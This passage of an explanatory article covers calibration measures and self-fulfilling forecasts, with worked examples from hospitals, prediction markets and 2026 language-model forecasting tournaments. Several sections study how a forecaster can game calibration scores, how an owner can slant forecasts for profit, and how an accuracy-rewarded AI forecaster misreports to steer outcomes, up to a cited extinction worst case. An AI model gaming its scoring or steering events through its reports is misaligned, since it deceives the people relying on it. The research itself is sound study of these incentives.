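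The problem is easier if the forecaster must submit all its forecasts before seeing any outcomes. It then can't adjust later forecasts to offset past errors, but it can still reduce the effect of chance by making its forecasts more alike. For 1,000 independent events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, an honest forecaster will typically show a calibration error of about 0.03 with ten bins, while one that says 50% every time will show about 0.01. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that all the calibration measures known before theirs can also favor dishonest forecasts. Replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes.

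An example with two patients, whose true risks are 30% and 70%, shows the cause of the fault. The measure squares the average error in each bin and weights the result by the bin's size. If the honest forecasts fall in separate bins, the expected penalty is 0.21. If the forecaster says 50% for both patients, the forecasts share a bin, their random errors partly cancel, and the expected penalty falls to 0.105.

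Hartline and colleagues fix this by squaring each bin's total error instead of its average, and dividing by T² only at the end. Let r be the stated probability and p the true one. If the outcomes are independent, the expected penalty is

(1/T²) · Σ over bins (Σ(r − p))² + (1/T²) · Σ p(1 − p).

The second term is the effect of chance. The forecaster can't reduce it, because the variances of independent outcomes add up to the same total however the forecasts fall into bins. The first term is zero for honest forecasts. Both reports about the two patients now have an expected penalty of 0.105. If each patient instead comes at random from a population where half have a 30% risk and half a 70% risk, honest forecasts have a lower expected penalty than saying 50% for everyone (0.105 versus 0.125).

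One recommended measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, splits the range from 0 to 1 into two bins and averages the penalty over all possible split points. This catches errors that a single bin would miss, where forecasts that are too high can cancel others that are too low.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, extended the approach to questions with several possible answers and tested it on image classifiers. Under the usual calibration error, more accurate classifiers looked better or worse calibrated than less accurate ones depending on whether the evaluator used 5 bins or 2,000. Under the truthful measures, the ranking stayed much the same.

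Lu and colleagues found a further problem with tests that check only the probability of a forecaster's top answer. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. An honest forecaster gives the first candidate 50% and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster that pretends the second candidate is the favourite, at 34%, has a lower expected error of 0.21, because whether the second candidate will win is less uncertain than whether the first will. The proposed correction adds a small penalty for wrong answers, which makes naming the true favourite the best choice again.

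All these results assume independent outcomes, and the election example breaks that assumption. Suppose two questions will both resolve yes if one candidate wins an even race and both resolve no otherwise. Under the averaged two-bin error, honestly reporting 50% for both has an expected penalty of 0.25. Reporting 21% for one and 79% for the other lowers it to about 0.20, because the two linked outcomes then often fall into different bins. The averaged two-bin error can therefore reward false forecasts when outcomes are linked, even though it is exactly truthful when they are independent.

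### When outcomes arrive one at a time

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no calibration measure can be complete, sound and exactly truthful if the forecaster sees each outcome before making its next forecast. The paper's simplest case resembles the repair trick. A forecaster faces n fair coin tosses followed by n certain events. Very rarely, every toss comes up tails, and an honest forecaster then has n forecasts of 50% with no successes, which looks badly calibrated. If it keeps forecasting 50% through the certain events, it ends up with n successes out of 2n and looks perfectly calibrated. With enough data, a complete and sound measure that ignores the order of events must give the second record a better score. A forecaster that lies only in this rare case therefore scores better on average than one that never lies. The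 full proof also covers measures that take order into account.

With ten tosses, this opportunity comes up once in 1,024 sequences. The gain from lying that Gokul and colleagues guarantee shrinks exponentially as the sequence gets longer, so their result does not rule out measures that are very nearly truthful.

Haghtalab and colleagues had already built an approximately truthful measure by averaging the smooth calibration error over random subsets of the forecasts. In the coin-toss blocks, the strategic forecaster balances each toss with a second forecast, but a random subset often includes only one of the two. Over 100 blocks, the imbalance in a random half of the forecasts has a standard deviation of about 3.5 events whether the forecaster is honest or not, so the balancing gives the strategic forecaster no advantage. In general, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a constant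 multiple of the lowest achievable one.

Gokul and colleagues bring that multiple very close to 1 for long sequences. They subtract an allowance for chance from the calibration error, count anything below zero as zero, and add a small multiple of the Brier score. The calibration error that an honest forecaster gets through bad luck usually falls within the allowance, so lying could do little to reduce it, and the Brier term penalizes lying. But the allowance can be large. Under one setting they permit, it is 0.1 for 10,000 forecasts, so the calibration part of the measure would be zero even for quite serious miscalibration.

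| Measure | Complete and sound? | Is honesty the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Yes | No |
| Smooth calibration error | Yes | Approximately, if all forecasts come before any outcome; otherwise no |
| Brier score | Sound but not complete | Yes |
| Averaged two-bin error | Yes | Yes, for independent events forecast before any outcome |
| Smooth error on random subsets | Yes | Within a constant factor, even in sequence |
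| Gokul and colleagues' measure | Yes | Almost exactly, for long sequences |

U-calibration measures how much decision-makers could lose by trusting the forecasts. According to *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), it isn't truthful either when forecasts are made in sequence, so a forecaster can sometimes improve its expected score by reporting probabilities it doesn't believe.

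For training or ranking forecasters, the average Brier or log score already makes honesty optimal and is simpler than any truthful calibration measure. Truthful calibration measures matter most when someone needs to measure calibration separately, for instance when a hospital will only buy a program whose calibration error is below a limit.

### Persuasion within a calibration budget

A limit on calibration error can leave room for another kind of strategic bias, in which the forecaster's owner slants forecasts to influence what users do. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies an owner who knows the true probability and a user who sees only the forecast. The user treats the forecast as the true probability and chooses the best action accordingly. The owner benefits more from some actions than others, and can slant the forecasts as long as the expected calibration error stays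 within a fixed limit.

Suppose a company sells a program that estimates patients' risk of sepsis, and earns a fee for every follow-up test. Doctors order the test when the program's estimate is 50% or more.

| Share of patients | True risk | Honest forecast | Slant with zero calibration error | Slant with a budget of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
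| 20% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% for a quarter of them, 10% for the rest |
| **Patients tested** | | **20%** | **60%** | **70%** |

The company can triple the number of tests without any calibration error. The first three groups have an average risk of exactly 50%, so giving them all a 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated. If the allowed calibration error is 0.04, the company can also give this forecast to a quarter of the low-risk patients. Only 44.3% of patients with a 50% forecast then develop sepsis, a gap of 5.7 percentage points that affects 70% of all patients.

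This follows Feng and Tang's solution for a user with two possible actions. The owner takes cases in descending order of true probability and gives each the lowest forecast that triggers the preferred action, until the budget runs out. Feng and Tang also solve a more general case, where the owner's payoff depends only on the forecast. One optimal strategy is then to make low forecasts too low and high forecasts too high, while keeping those in between accurate. Either kind of distortion may be absent, as in the sepsis example. The owner uses the budget where each point of miscalibration adds the most to the payoff.

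Feng and Tang note that neural networks are often overconfident in a similar way, and suggest that their theory may explain this if one treats the training loss as the owner's payoff. This explanation is speculative, because they prove the result only for simple payoffs, and a network can become overconfident without anyone wanting to persuade its users.

The calibrated slant makes the forecasts worthless to the doctors. When the true average risk is 50%, the doctors are indifferent between testing and not testing, so they do no better than if they never tested anyone, and with the budget of 0.04 they do worse. The guarantee that Collina and colleagues proved for calibrated forecasts doesn't prevent this, because the slanted forecasts no longer separate the high-risk patients from the rest.

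Feng and Tang assume that users take the forecasts at face value. A doctor who knew how the company produced its forecasts would stop testing patients with a 50% forecast once the true risk among them fell to 44%. In one of Feng and Tang's examples, the user does better when the owner may miscalibrate slightly than when the forecasts must be perfectly calibrated, so a larger miscalibration budget doesn't always mean more harm. The owner can also pass a calibration test without knowing the true probabilities. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies a sender who doesn't know how events arise and still pursues its own payoff while keeping its forecasts approximately calibrated.

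A multicalibration test could expose the sepsis company's slant if the evaluator knew which patient data identify the high-risk group. Comparing Brier scores would also help, since honest forecasts would score 0.158, while the calibrated slant scores 0.186 and the slant with a budget of 0.04 scores 0.202. A hospital that sees only the company's forecasts cannot know that 0.158 was possible, so it would need a second forecaster with access to the same patient data.

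## Forecasts that change outcomes without any strategy: hospitals and prediction markets

The sepsis company slanted its forecasts on purpose, but forecasts can also change outcomes when nobody is trying to influence anyone. In some of the clearest cases, a hospital program predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withhold a burdensome treatment because it seems futile, and the patient dies. The prediction then counts as correct.

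A forecast can also lead people to prevent the outcome it predicts, as with the schools that helped pupils who had low forecasts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example in which staff follow up patients with a high forecast risk of readmission, and some of them stay well.

### A harmful model that passes its checks

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to limit it to those likely to live longest. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts lower chances of survival for them and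 the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

Suppose the hospital has 200 such patients a year, and radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours but doesn't change it for those with slow-growing ones.

| Tumour | Patients | Forecast survival | Survivors when all are treated | Survivors when the model decides |
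|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 100 | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing | 100 | 40% | 40 | 20 |
| **Total** | **200** | | **100** | **80** |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the forecasts do better on most of the usual checks. The ranking score below is the chance that a survivor had a higher forecast than a patient who died, counting ties as half.

| Check | Before deployment | After deployment | After retraining |
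|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The ranking score rises because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened. Only the calibration error shows a problem, since the model still forecasts 40% survival for a group in which 20% now survive. Retraining the model on the new data, or fitting a calibrator, would lower that forecast to 20% and return the calibration error to zero. But the hospital would still withhold radiotherapy from the same patients, and the twenty extra deaths would recur every year.

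### When better accuracy means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a simple setting with one treatment, a yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no fact about each patient. Before the prediction model is deployed, the hospital treats everyone or no one. Afterwards, it treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The outcome may be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack. The mix of patients is the same before and after deployment.

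Deployment does harm if it takes treatment away from a group that benefits from it, or gives treatment to a group that the treatment hurts. Only one group's treatment changes, so the ranking score rises if the group with the better outlook improves or if the group with the worse outlook declines. Telling these two cases apart requires knowing which groups the hospital treated before deployment.

| Before deployment | The model directs treatment to | If the ranking score rises | If the ranking score falls |
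|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy case belongs in the first row. If doctors give a treatment only to patients with a good outlook, and the treatment harms neither group, the ranking score cannot fall. This is true however well the model ranked past patients, so a good validation study on old records offers no protection. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful deployments that raised the ranking score by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. The simulations show that such harm is possible under ordinary conditions, but they don't measure how often it occurs in real hospitals.

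Doctors do use forecasts this way. The Manchester score, for instance, helps them avoid overtreating small-cell lung cancer patients who have a poor outlook. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar, hypothetical rule for ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. Under this rule, a hospital would refuse ECMO to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, including some who have had stem-cell transplants. If the machines later improved enough to save these patients, the hospital wouldn't find out, because none of them would receive the treatment.

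A hospital can also make the opposite mistake and scrap a helpful model because its accuracy fell. Suppose that, without preventive treatment, 100 patients have a 40% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 20% risk. The hospital then gives the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. Both groups now have a 20% risk, so the model's ranking score falls from 0.62 to 0.50, no better than guessing. Its calibration error rises to 0.10, as in the radiotherapy example, but here patients have twenty fewer heart attacks.

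### Calibrated before and after

The calibration error rose in both examples because deployment changed the outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this has to happen in their setting whenever a model that was calibrated on past data changes decisions that matter. For a given group of patients, let s₀ and s₁ be the survival rates before and after deployment, t₀ and t₁ the shares of the group receiving treatment, and e the amount by which treatment raises survival. Then

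s₁ − s₀ = (t₁ − t₀) · e.

For the patients with fast-growing tumours, this is (0 − 1) × 0.2 = −0.2. If the model's forecast is right both before and after deployment, s₀ and s₁ both equal that forecast, so the left side is zero. Then either the group's treatment did not change or the treatment does not affect survival.

They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This goes too far, because withdrawing a treatment that has no effect on survival can still help patients. If the hospital had stopped treating slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 60%, the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, and 100 patients a year would have avoided the side effects, which was the hospital's aim.

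The proof also assumes that each forecast applies to only one kind of patient. In a larger model, two kinds of patient might get the same forecast, and opposite changes in their survival could cancel out, like the errors on elections and wars in the earlier example. So in practice a stable calibration record doesn't even guarantee that outcomes stayed the same.

### Data that would reveal the harm

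The best evidence would come from a cluster randomised trial that randomly decides which doctors see the forecasts. Researchers would then compare patients' outcomes rather than the forecasts' accuracy. In the radiotherapy example, 50% of patients would survive under doctors without the model and 40% under doctors with it. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 400 patients in each arm if the trial randomised patients individually, and more if it randomised doctors, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

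Even without a trial, the hospital can track treatment and survival in each group of patients. Its records would show that survival among patients with fast-growing tumours halved when their radiotherapy stopped, while survival among the other patients stayed the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that such before-and-after comparisons can mislead if something else changed at the same time. They also criticise American and European regulators for focusing their monitoring guidance on predictive performance.

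Records help less once the hospital has treated every patient in a group the same way for years. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that some prophecies change only how a patient dies, because the patient would have died with or without treatment. If no patients with fast-growing tumours receive radiotherapy, 20% survive whether or not the treatment would have saved more, so the hospital can't learn whether radiotherapy would have helped.

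*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for cases where doctors had no AI forecast or treated the patient despite a poor one. Patients treated despite a poor forecast might have done better anyway, because doctors probably override the forecast when a patient looks stronger than the data suggest. A model that forecasts survival separately with and without treatment would be more useful for deciding whether to treat, but it too needs data on similar patients who received different care.

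### Language-model forecasters in 2026

Language models have only recently become accurate enough at general forecasting for many people to act on their predictions. An AI first won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament for people and machines, in September 2026. AIs took first, second and fifth place, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for about $2,000. The London start-up Mantic beat every human and every bot except one called laertes, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026).

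Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that forecasters on Metaculus gave a machine a 15% chance of winning the tournament while it was under way.

A single cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a great deal. A bot from the start-up Preseen came third in the spring cup but had dropped to 40th partway through the summer one. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran a more careful comparison, matching a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of top bots on 99 questions. The bots' average score, where zero means parity, was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals still outscored every bot.

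The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also found in July that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled humans on that benchmark. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, reports this finding but compares the recent cup results to exhibition matches. The evidence supports rough parity on questions that resolve within months, but it provides little information about forecasts over several years.

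### From a forecast to a price or an outcome

Some developers trade on their forecasts. The Hindustan Times reports that the start-up FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, an American prediction market. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. That return is weak evidence about AI traders in general, because people mostly hear about the winners.

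This trading moves prices. An AI that gives an event a 60% chance will buy a contract that costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the event happens, and its buying pushes the price up. Astral Codex Ten explains that a trader can often invest only a few thousand dollars before the mispricing disappears. The Preseen developer didn't expect to repeat his gains, because his AI had already made most of the easy profits.

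For many questions, an AI's trading affects the market price but not the outcome. Buying contracts on the size of a hantavirus outbreak, for example, doesn't change how many people are infected. But the price is no longer an independent check on the AI's forecast, since the AI's own buying may have moved it towards that forecast. An evaluator should therefore score a trading AI against what eventually happened, not against later prices.

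In finance, a forecast can move the price it predicts. Suppose an AI predicts that a share now trading at $98 will close above $100, and several hedge funds buy it on that advice. Their purchases may push the price over $100 even if nothing about the company has changed. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane told AFP that its forecasts were probably already having a "small impact" on markets because customers use them when making trading decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. He did not quantify the effect.

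Forecasts for companies and governments can change events more directly. Mantic has worked for the British government and gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its sector. If Mantic told the company that a strict new rule was likely, the company might lobby against the rule, making it less likely, or comply early, making it easier to pass. There is no public evidence that any of Mantic's forecasts has had such an effect.

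Older forecasts may have changed events in this way. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* describes a 2014 projection that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention. The number proved far too high, but the projection later got some of the credit for prompting the international response that helped contain the disease.

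### Correlated errors and the human crowd

A forecast has more influence when many people receive the same one. Consulting several AIs may not protect against this, because they may all make the same mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors (the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 or 0) was 0.77, or 0.78 excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three behave almost like a single forecaster.

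The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose half of all events happen, and two models guess at random around 50%, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each set of guesses has a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86.

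These models share no bias, yet their errors are more strongly correlated than those Spiro measured. Two forecasters who both state the true probability would have an error correlation of 1. Spiro says correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but a fair comparison would need individual human forecasts on the same questions. The direction of the errors Spiro measured is better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

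Spiro then tested whether the models had influenced human forecasters, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For each question, he measured how far the crowd's forecast moved between the start of that month and February 2023. He compared this with the gap between the crowd's earlier forecast and the models' forecast. The crowd tended to move towards the models, with a correlation of 0.20 (p = 0.007).

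But people also learn from the news, and the models' forecasts were informative, so the crowd's updates and the models' forecasts could both point towards the truth without either influencing the other. Spiro therefore fitted a regression that also included the gap between the crowd's earlier forecast and the eventual outcome.

| Gap from the crowd's earlier forecast to | Share of the gap the crowd closed | p-value |
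|---|---|---|
| The eventual outcome | 6.1% | below 0.001 |
| The models' forecast | 2.3% | 0.36 |

After adjusting for updating towards the truth, the models' apparent influence was no longer distinguishable from zero. There could still be a small influence, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7% to 7.3% and the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Spiro estimates that reliably detecting an effect that small would take about 500 questions.

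A more serious problem is that Spiro collected the forecasts in 2025, from models that didn't exist in the winter of 2022–23. No one on Metaculus could have consulted them, so the test works only if ChatGPT would have given similar answers at the time. The Metaculus crowd was also far more accurate than the models, with a Brier score of 0.084 against 0.161 for the best model, so it had little reason to follow an AI. People with less experience, or with access to the stronger AI forecasters of 2026, might defer more.

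### Foresight and influence leave the same record

Spiro's regression and the hospital trial address the same problem. When events move towards a forecast, the forecaster may have anticipated them or helped to cause them. A calibration check can't be used to distinguish the two, because it compares the forecast only with what happened after people had read it.

Suppose an AI gives each of 100 planned mergers a 70% chance of going through, its clients act on the forecasts, and 70 of the mergers succeed. Perhaps all 70 would have succeeded anyway, or perhaps only 40 would have and the forecasts persuaded investors to back the other 30. In both cases, the AI is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. In terms of the reaction function, calibration at 70% requires only that f(0.7) = 0.7, so it doesn't show what would have happened after a different forecast or no forecast.

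To tell the two cases apart, the AI's owner could keep a random half of the forecasts secret until the mergers were settled. If about 70% of the mergers succeeded in both halves, the forecasts had little effect on average. If 70% succeeded where clients saw the forecast and 40% where they didn't, the forecasts caused much of the difference. With 50 mergers in each half, chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. The owner has to arrange this in advance, because an ordinary track record doesn't show what would have happened if the clients hadn't seen the forecasts.

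## Why rewarding accuracy fails when the forecast moves the outcome

The hospital programs changed outcomes by accident. A forecaster that could predict how people will react to its forecasts might change outcomes deliberately, and a reward for accuracy would give it a reason to. The proof that honest reporting scores best doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the forecast doesn't change the event's probability. Oesterheld and colleagues analyzed this case with a model in which the forecaster knows how the event's probability depends on its report, but the person who sets the scoring rule doesn't. The forecaster reports whatever number has the best expected score.

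### A forecaster that talks down a shortage

Suppose a government publishes an AI's forecast of a petrol shortage. Drivers who expect a shortage fill their tanks early, which makes one more likely. The chance of a shortage is 20% if the forecast is 0%, 50% if the forecast is 100%, and rises evenly in between:

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.3p.

Only one forecast is self-fulfilling. Setting p = 0.2 + 0.3p gives p = 0.2/0.7, or 28.6%.

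The expected Brier score has the same form as before, with f(p) in place of the fixed belief q:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term penalises inaccuracy, and the second is the event's own uncertainty, which the forecaster can now change. Substituting f gives 0.4p² − 0.1p + 0.2, which is lowest at p = 0.1/0.8 = 0.125.

| Report | Chance of a shortage after the report | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
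|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 12.5% | 23.75% | 0.013 | 0.181 | 0.194 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.004 | 0.192 | 0.196 |
| 28.6% (self-fulfilling) | 28.6% | 0 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 50% | 35% | 0.023 | 0.228 | 0.250 |

The forecaster scores best by announcing 12.5% while believing the chance is 23.75%. It loses 0.013 through inaccuracy and gains 0.023 because a shortage is now less likely and therefore easier to predict. Even reporting 0% scores better than the honest forecast.

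In this setting, a forecaster can nearly always improve its score by misreporting slightly. If it moves its report a little away from 28.6%, the gain from making the event more predictable is larger than the penalty for inaccuracy, because the gain grows in proportion to the move and the penalty grows with its square.

A government might welcome a forecaster that makes shortages less likely, but the Brier score doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones. If the same numbers described a ceasefire that each side joins only when it expects the other to, the forecaster would understate the chance of a ceasefire and so make one less likely. If the self-fulfilling forecast were 71.4% instead of 28.6%, the forecaster would overstate the chance, announcing 87.5% when the true chance was 76.25%.

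The forecast is less distorted when warnings make people more careful. Suppose f(p) = 0.5 − 0.3p, so that a higher forecast lowers the risk. The self-fulfilling forecast is 38.5%, but the best-scoring report is 40.6%, which makes the true chance 37.8%. The forecaster overstates the danger slightly because the extra caution moves the risk further from 50%.

### How large the error can get

The same calculation works for any smooth scoring rule. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast of p, with higher scores better, and let g(p) be the slope of G. The expected score of a report p when the true probability is q is then G(p) + g(p)(q − p). Putting f(p) in place of q and setting the derivative to zero gives the condition that the best report must meet, unless it is exactly 0% or 100%:

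p − f(p) = f′(p) · g(p)/g′(p).

The left side is the error in the report. On the right, f′(p) is the forecaster's influence, meaning how far the true probability moves for each point that the report moves. The slope g(p) is what the forecaster gains when the event becomes more predictable in the direction that the rule favours. The term g′(p) is the weight w(p) from the section on training, which measures how heavily the rule punishes a small error near p. For the Brier score, the condition becomes

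p − f(p) = f′(p) · (p − 0.5).

At a report of 12.5%, this gives 0.3 × (−0.375) = −0.1125, which matches the error in the table.

The error disappears only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or if g(p) is zero, as it is for the Brier score at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that these cases have probability zero when the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions.

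The condition also limits the error to half the steepest slope of f under the Brier score and about 0.22 times that slope under the log score. For the petrol forecast, these limits are 15 and 6.7 percentage points. If each extra point in the forecast moved the outcome by only 0.02 points, the Brier limit would be one point. Most forecasts probably have little influence on what they describe, so an accuracy reward would hardly distort them.

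A forecast with a small error can still have a large effect on the outcome. Suppose a company can raise money only if investors expect others to join. Its chance of success is 2.4% if the forecast is 0%, rises by 0.97 points for each point of the forecast, and levels off at 80%. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 80%, with an expected Brier score of 0.16. A report of 0% scores better, at 0.024, because it makes the company almost certain to fail. Its calibration error would be just 2.4 points. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are reaction functions with a slope just below 1 for which the best-scoring report is nearly 100 points from the only self-fulfilling forecast.

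### Changing the scoring rule

The right side of the condition depends on the rule as well as on the forecaster's influence, so a designer can look for a rule that makes g(p)/g′(p) small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues found one for events with two outcomes, G(p) = e^(Kp)/K. Its ratio g(p)/g′(p) is always 1/K, so the designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a large enough K. The table compares three strictly proper rules in the petrol example.

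| Scoring rule | Best-scoring report | True chance after the report | Error in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 12.5% | 23.75% | 11.25 points too low |
| Log | 19.0% | 25.7% | 6.7 points too low |
| Exponential, K = 30 | 30% | 29% | 1 point too high |

The same forecaster, with the same knowledge, gives three different answers only because the scoring rule changes, so the error is strategic bias.

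The exponential rule penalizes errors at high probabilities far more than errors at low ones. With K = 30, it penalizes a small error near 67% about 150 times as heavily as the same error near 50%, and an error near 90% about 26 billion times as heavily as one near 10%. A model trained with it would learn almost nothing about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with an equally strong guarantee has this kind of imbalance, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

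The exponential rule also gives a higher reward for honest forecasts of high probabilities than for honest forecasts of low ones. A forecaster rewarded this way reports almost exactly what it believes but benefits if the shortage happens. Reversing the rule so that low probabilities earn more would give it a reason to prevent the shortage.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, because a forecast can be wrong in two or more directions. Honest forecasts that earn the same expected score form curves, and the proof constructs a world in which a false report along such a curve moves the true probabilities towards a higher score. Making the score steeper doesn't help, because it increases the penalty for errors along the curve and the reward for moving the world by the same proportion.

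This result shows that no rule is perfect, but it doesn't exclude fairly good ones. The proof shows that when the forecaster's influence is slight, the unavoidable error is at least about 0.013 times that influence. An error that small would rarely matter in practice, though the true minimum may be larger.

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with five possible outcomes and the Brier score. They generated 1,000 random linear reaction functions and found the best report for 948 of them (the other runs took more than two minutes). The average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.10, which is about the same as overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by the same amount. In a quarter of the cases, the distance was above 0.138, or roughly ten points each way. The error correlated somewhat more strongly with how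 unevenly the self-fulfilling forecast spread probability across the outcomes (0.41) than with the forecaster's influence (0.31).

These simulated worlds give the forecaster far more power than most real situations do, because announcing any outcome with certainty could lead to any set of probabilities. The simulations show that large errors are common when forecasts strongly influence outcomes, but nobody has measured how strongly real forecasts influence them.

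### Accurate forecasts and extreme outcomes

Requiring the forecaster to announce only self-fulfilling forecasts would remove the error but not the incentive to influence events. For example, if 10% and 50% are both self-fulfilling, the expected Brier score is 0.09 for announcing 10% and 0.25 for announcing 50%. Because a lower score is better, the forecaster will choose 10%, whether the event is a war or a peace treaty.

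Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, a self-fulfilling forecast that lies between two others never has the highest expected score of the three. With two outcomes, only the highest or lowest self-fulfilling forecast can score best. This is because G curves upwards, so its value at a point in the middle is always below its value at one or both ends. The Brier and log scores treat "yes" and "no" alike, so they favour whichever self-fulfilling forecast is furthest from 50%. The exponential rule favours the highest. In the newspaper example, where 10%, 60% and 90% were all self-fulfilling, it would favour forecasting a 90% chance of a bank run.

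The worry for AI safety is that a forecaster with influence over many events could raise its score by making the world as a whole more predictable. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) mentions human extinction as the worst case, since a world without people would be easier to predict. Causing that would take enormous influence and a plan that extends far beyond choosing one number. The mathematical result is much more modest and shows only which accurate forecast scores best.

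### When an accurate public forecast exists

In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be right even when people react to it, if their reaction changes gradually with the forecast. The argument in the first section covers events with two outcomes. For more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which guarantees at least one self-fulfilling forecast whenever f is continuous.

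The guarantee fails when decisions change abruptly, as they often do where officials act on thresholds. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast for these patients can be correct, because a forecast above 70% brings the extra care that lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or less leaves the risk at 90%.

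The best-scoring forecast in this case is exactly 70%, the closest the forecaster can get to 90% without triggering the care that would save most of the patients. Its expected Brier score is 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any forecast high enough to trigger that care. Rewarding accuracy therefore favors the forecast that causes the most deaths, even though the score includes no preference about patients.

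### Retraining until the forecast stops moving

Developers often respond to changes in the world by retraining their models on fresh data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) studies what happens when each version of a model changes the data used to train the next. It calls a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when every model is judged on the data its own deployment would produce. It calls a model performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that the first model's deployment produces, with those data held fixed.

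In the petrol example, the optimal forecast is 12.5% and the stable one is 28.6%. A forecast is stable if no other forecast would score better on average, given how often shortages follow its publication. Shortages follow a 12.5% forecast 23.75% of the time, so 23.75% would score better and 12.5% isn't stable. They follow a 28.6% forecast 28.6% of the time, so no other forecast would score better. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the self-fulfilling ones.

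Repeated retraining replaces each forecast p with f(p). Starting from 90%, the forecasts run

90%, 47%, 34.1%, 30.2%, 29.1%, 28.7%,

and continue towards 28.6%. Starting from 12.5%, they rise to 23.75%, 27.1% and 28.1%. Each round reduces the remaining gap to 30% of its previous size, because f has a slope of 0.3. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable point if the loss function is suitably smooth and curved and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. For the Brier score, it is enough that the slope of f stays below 1. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes this theorem as an algorithmic counterpart to the economists' result, since it supplies a way to find a stable point. It also doesn't require that anyone could have predicted the outcome perfectly in private.

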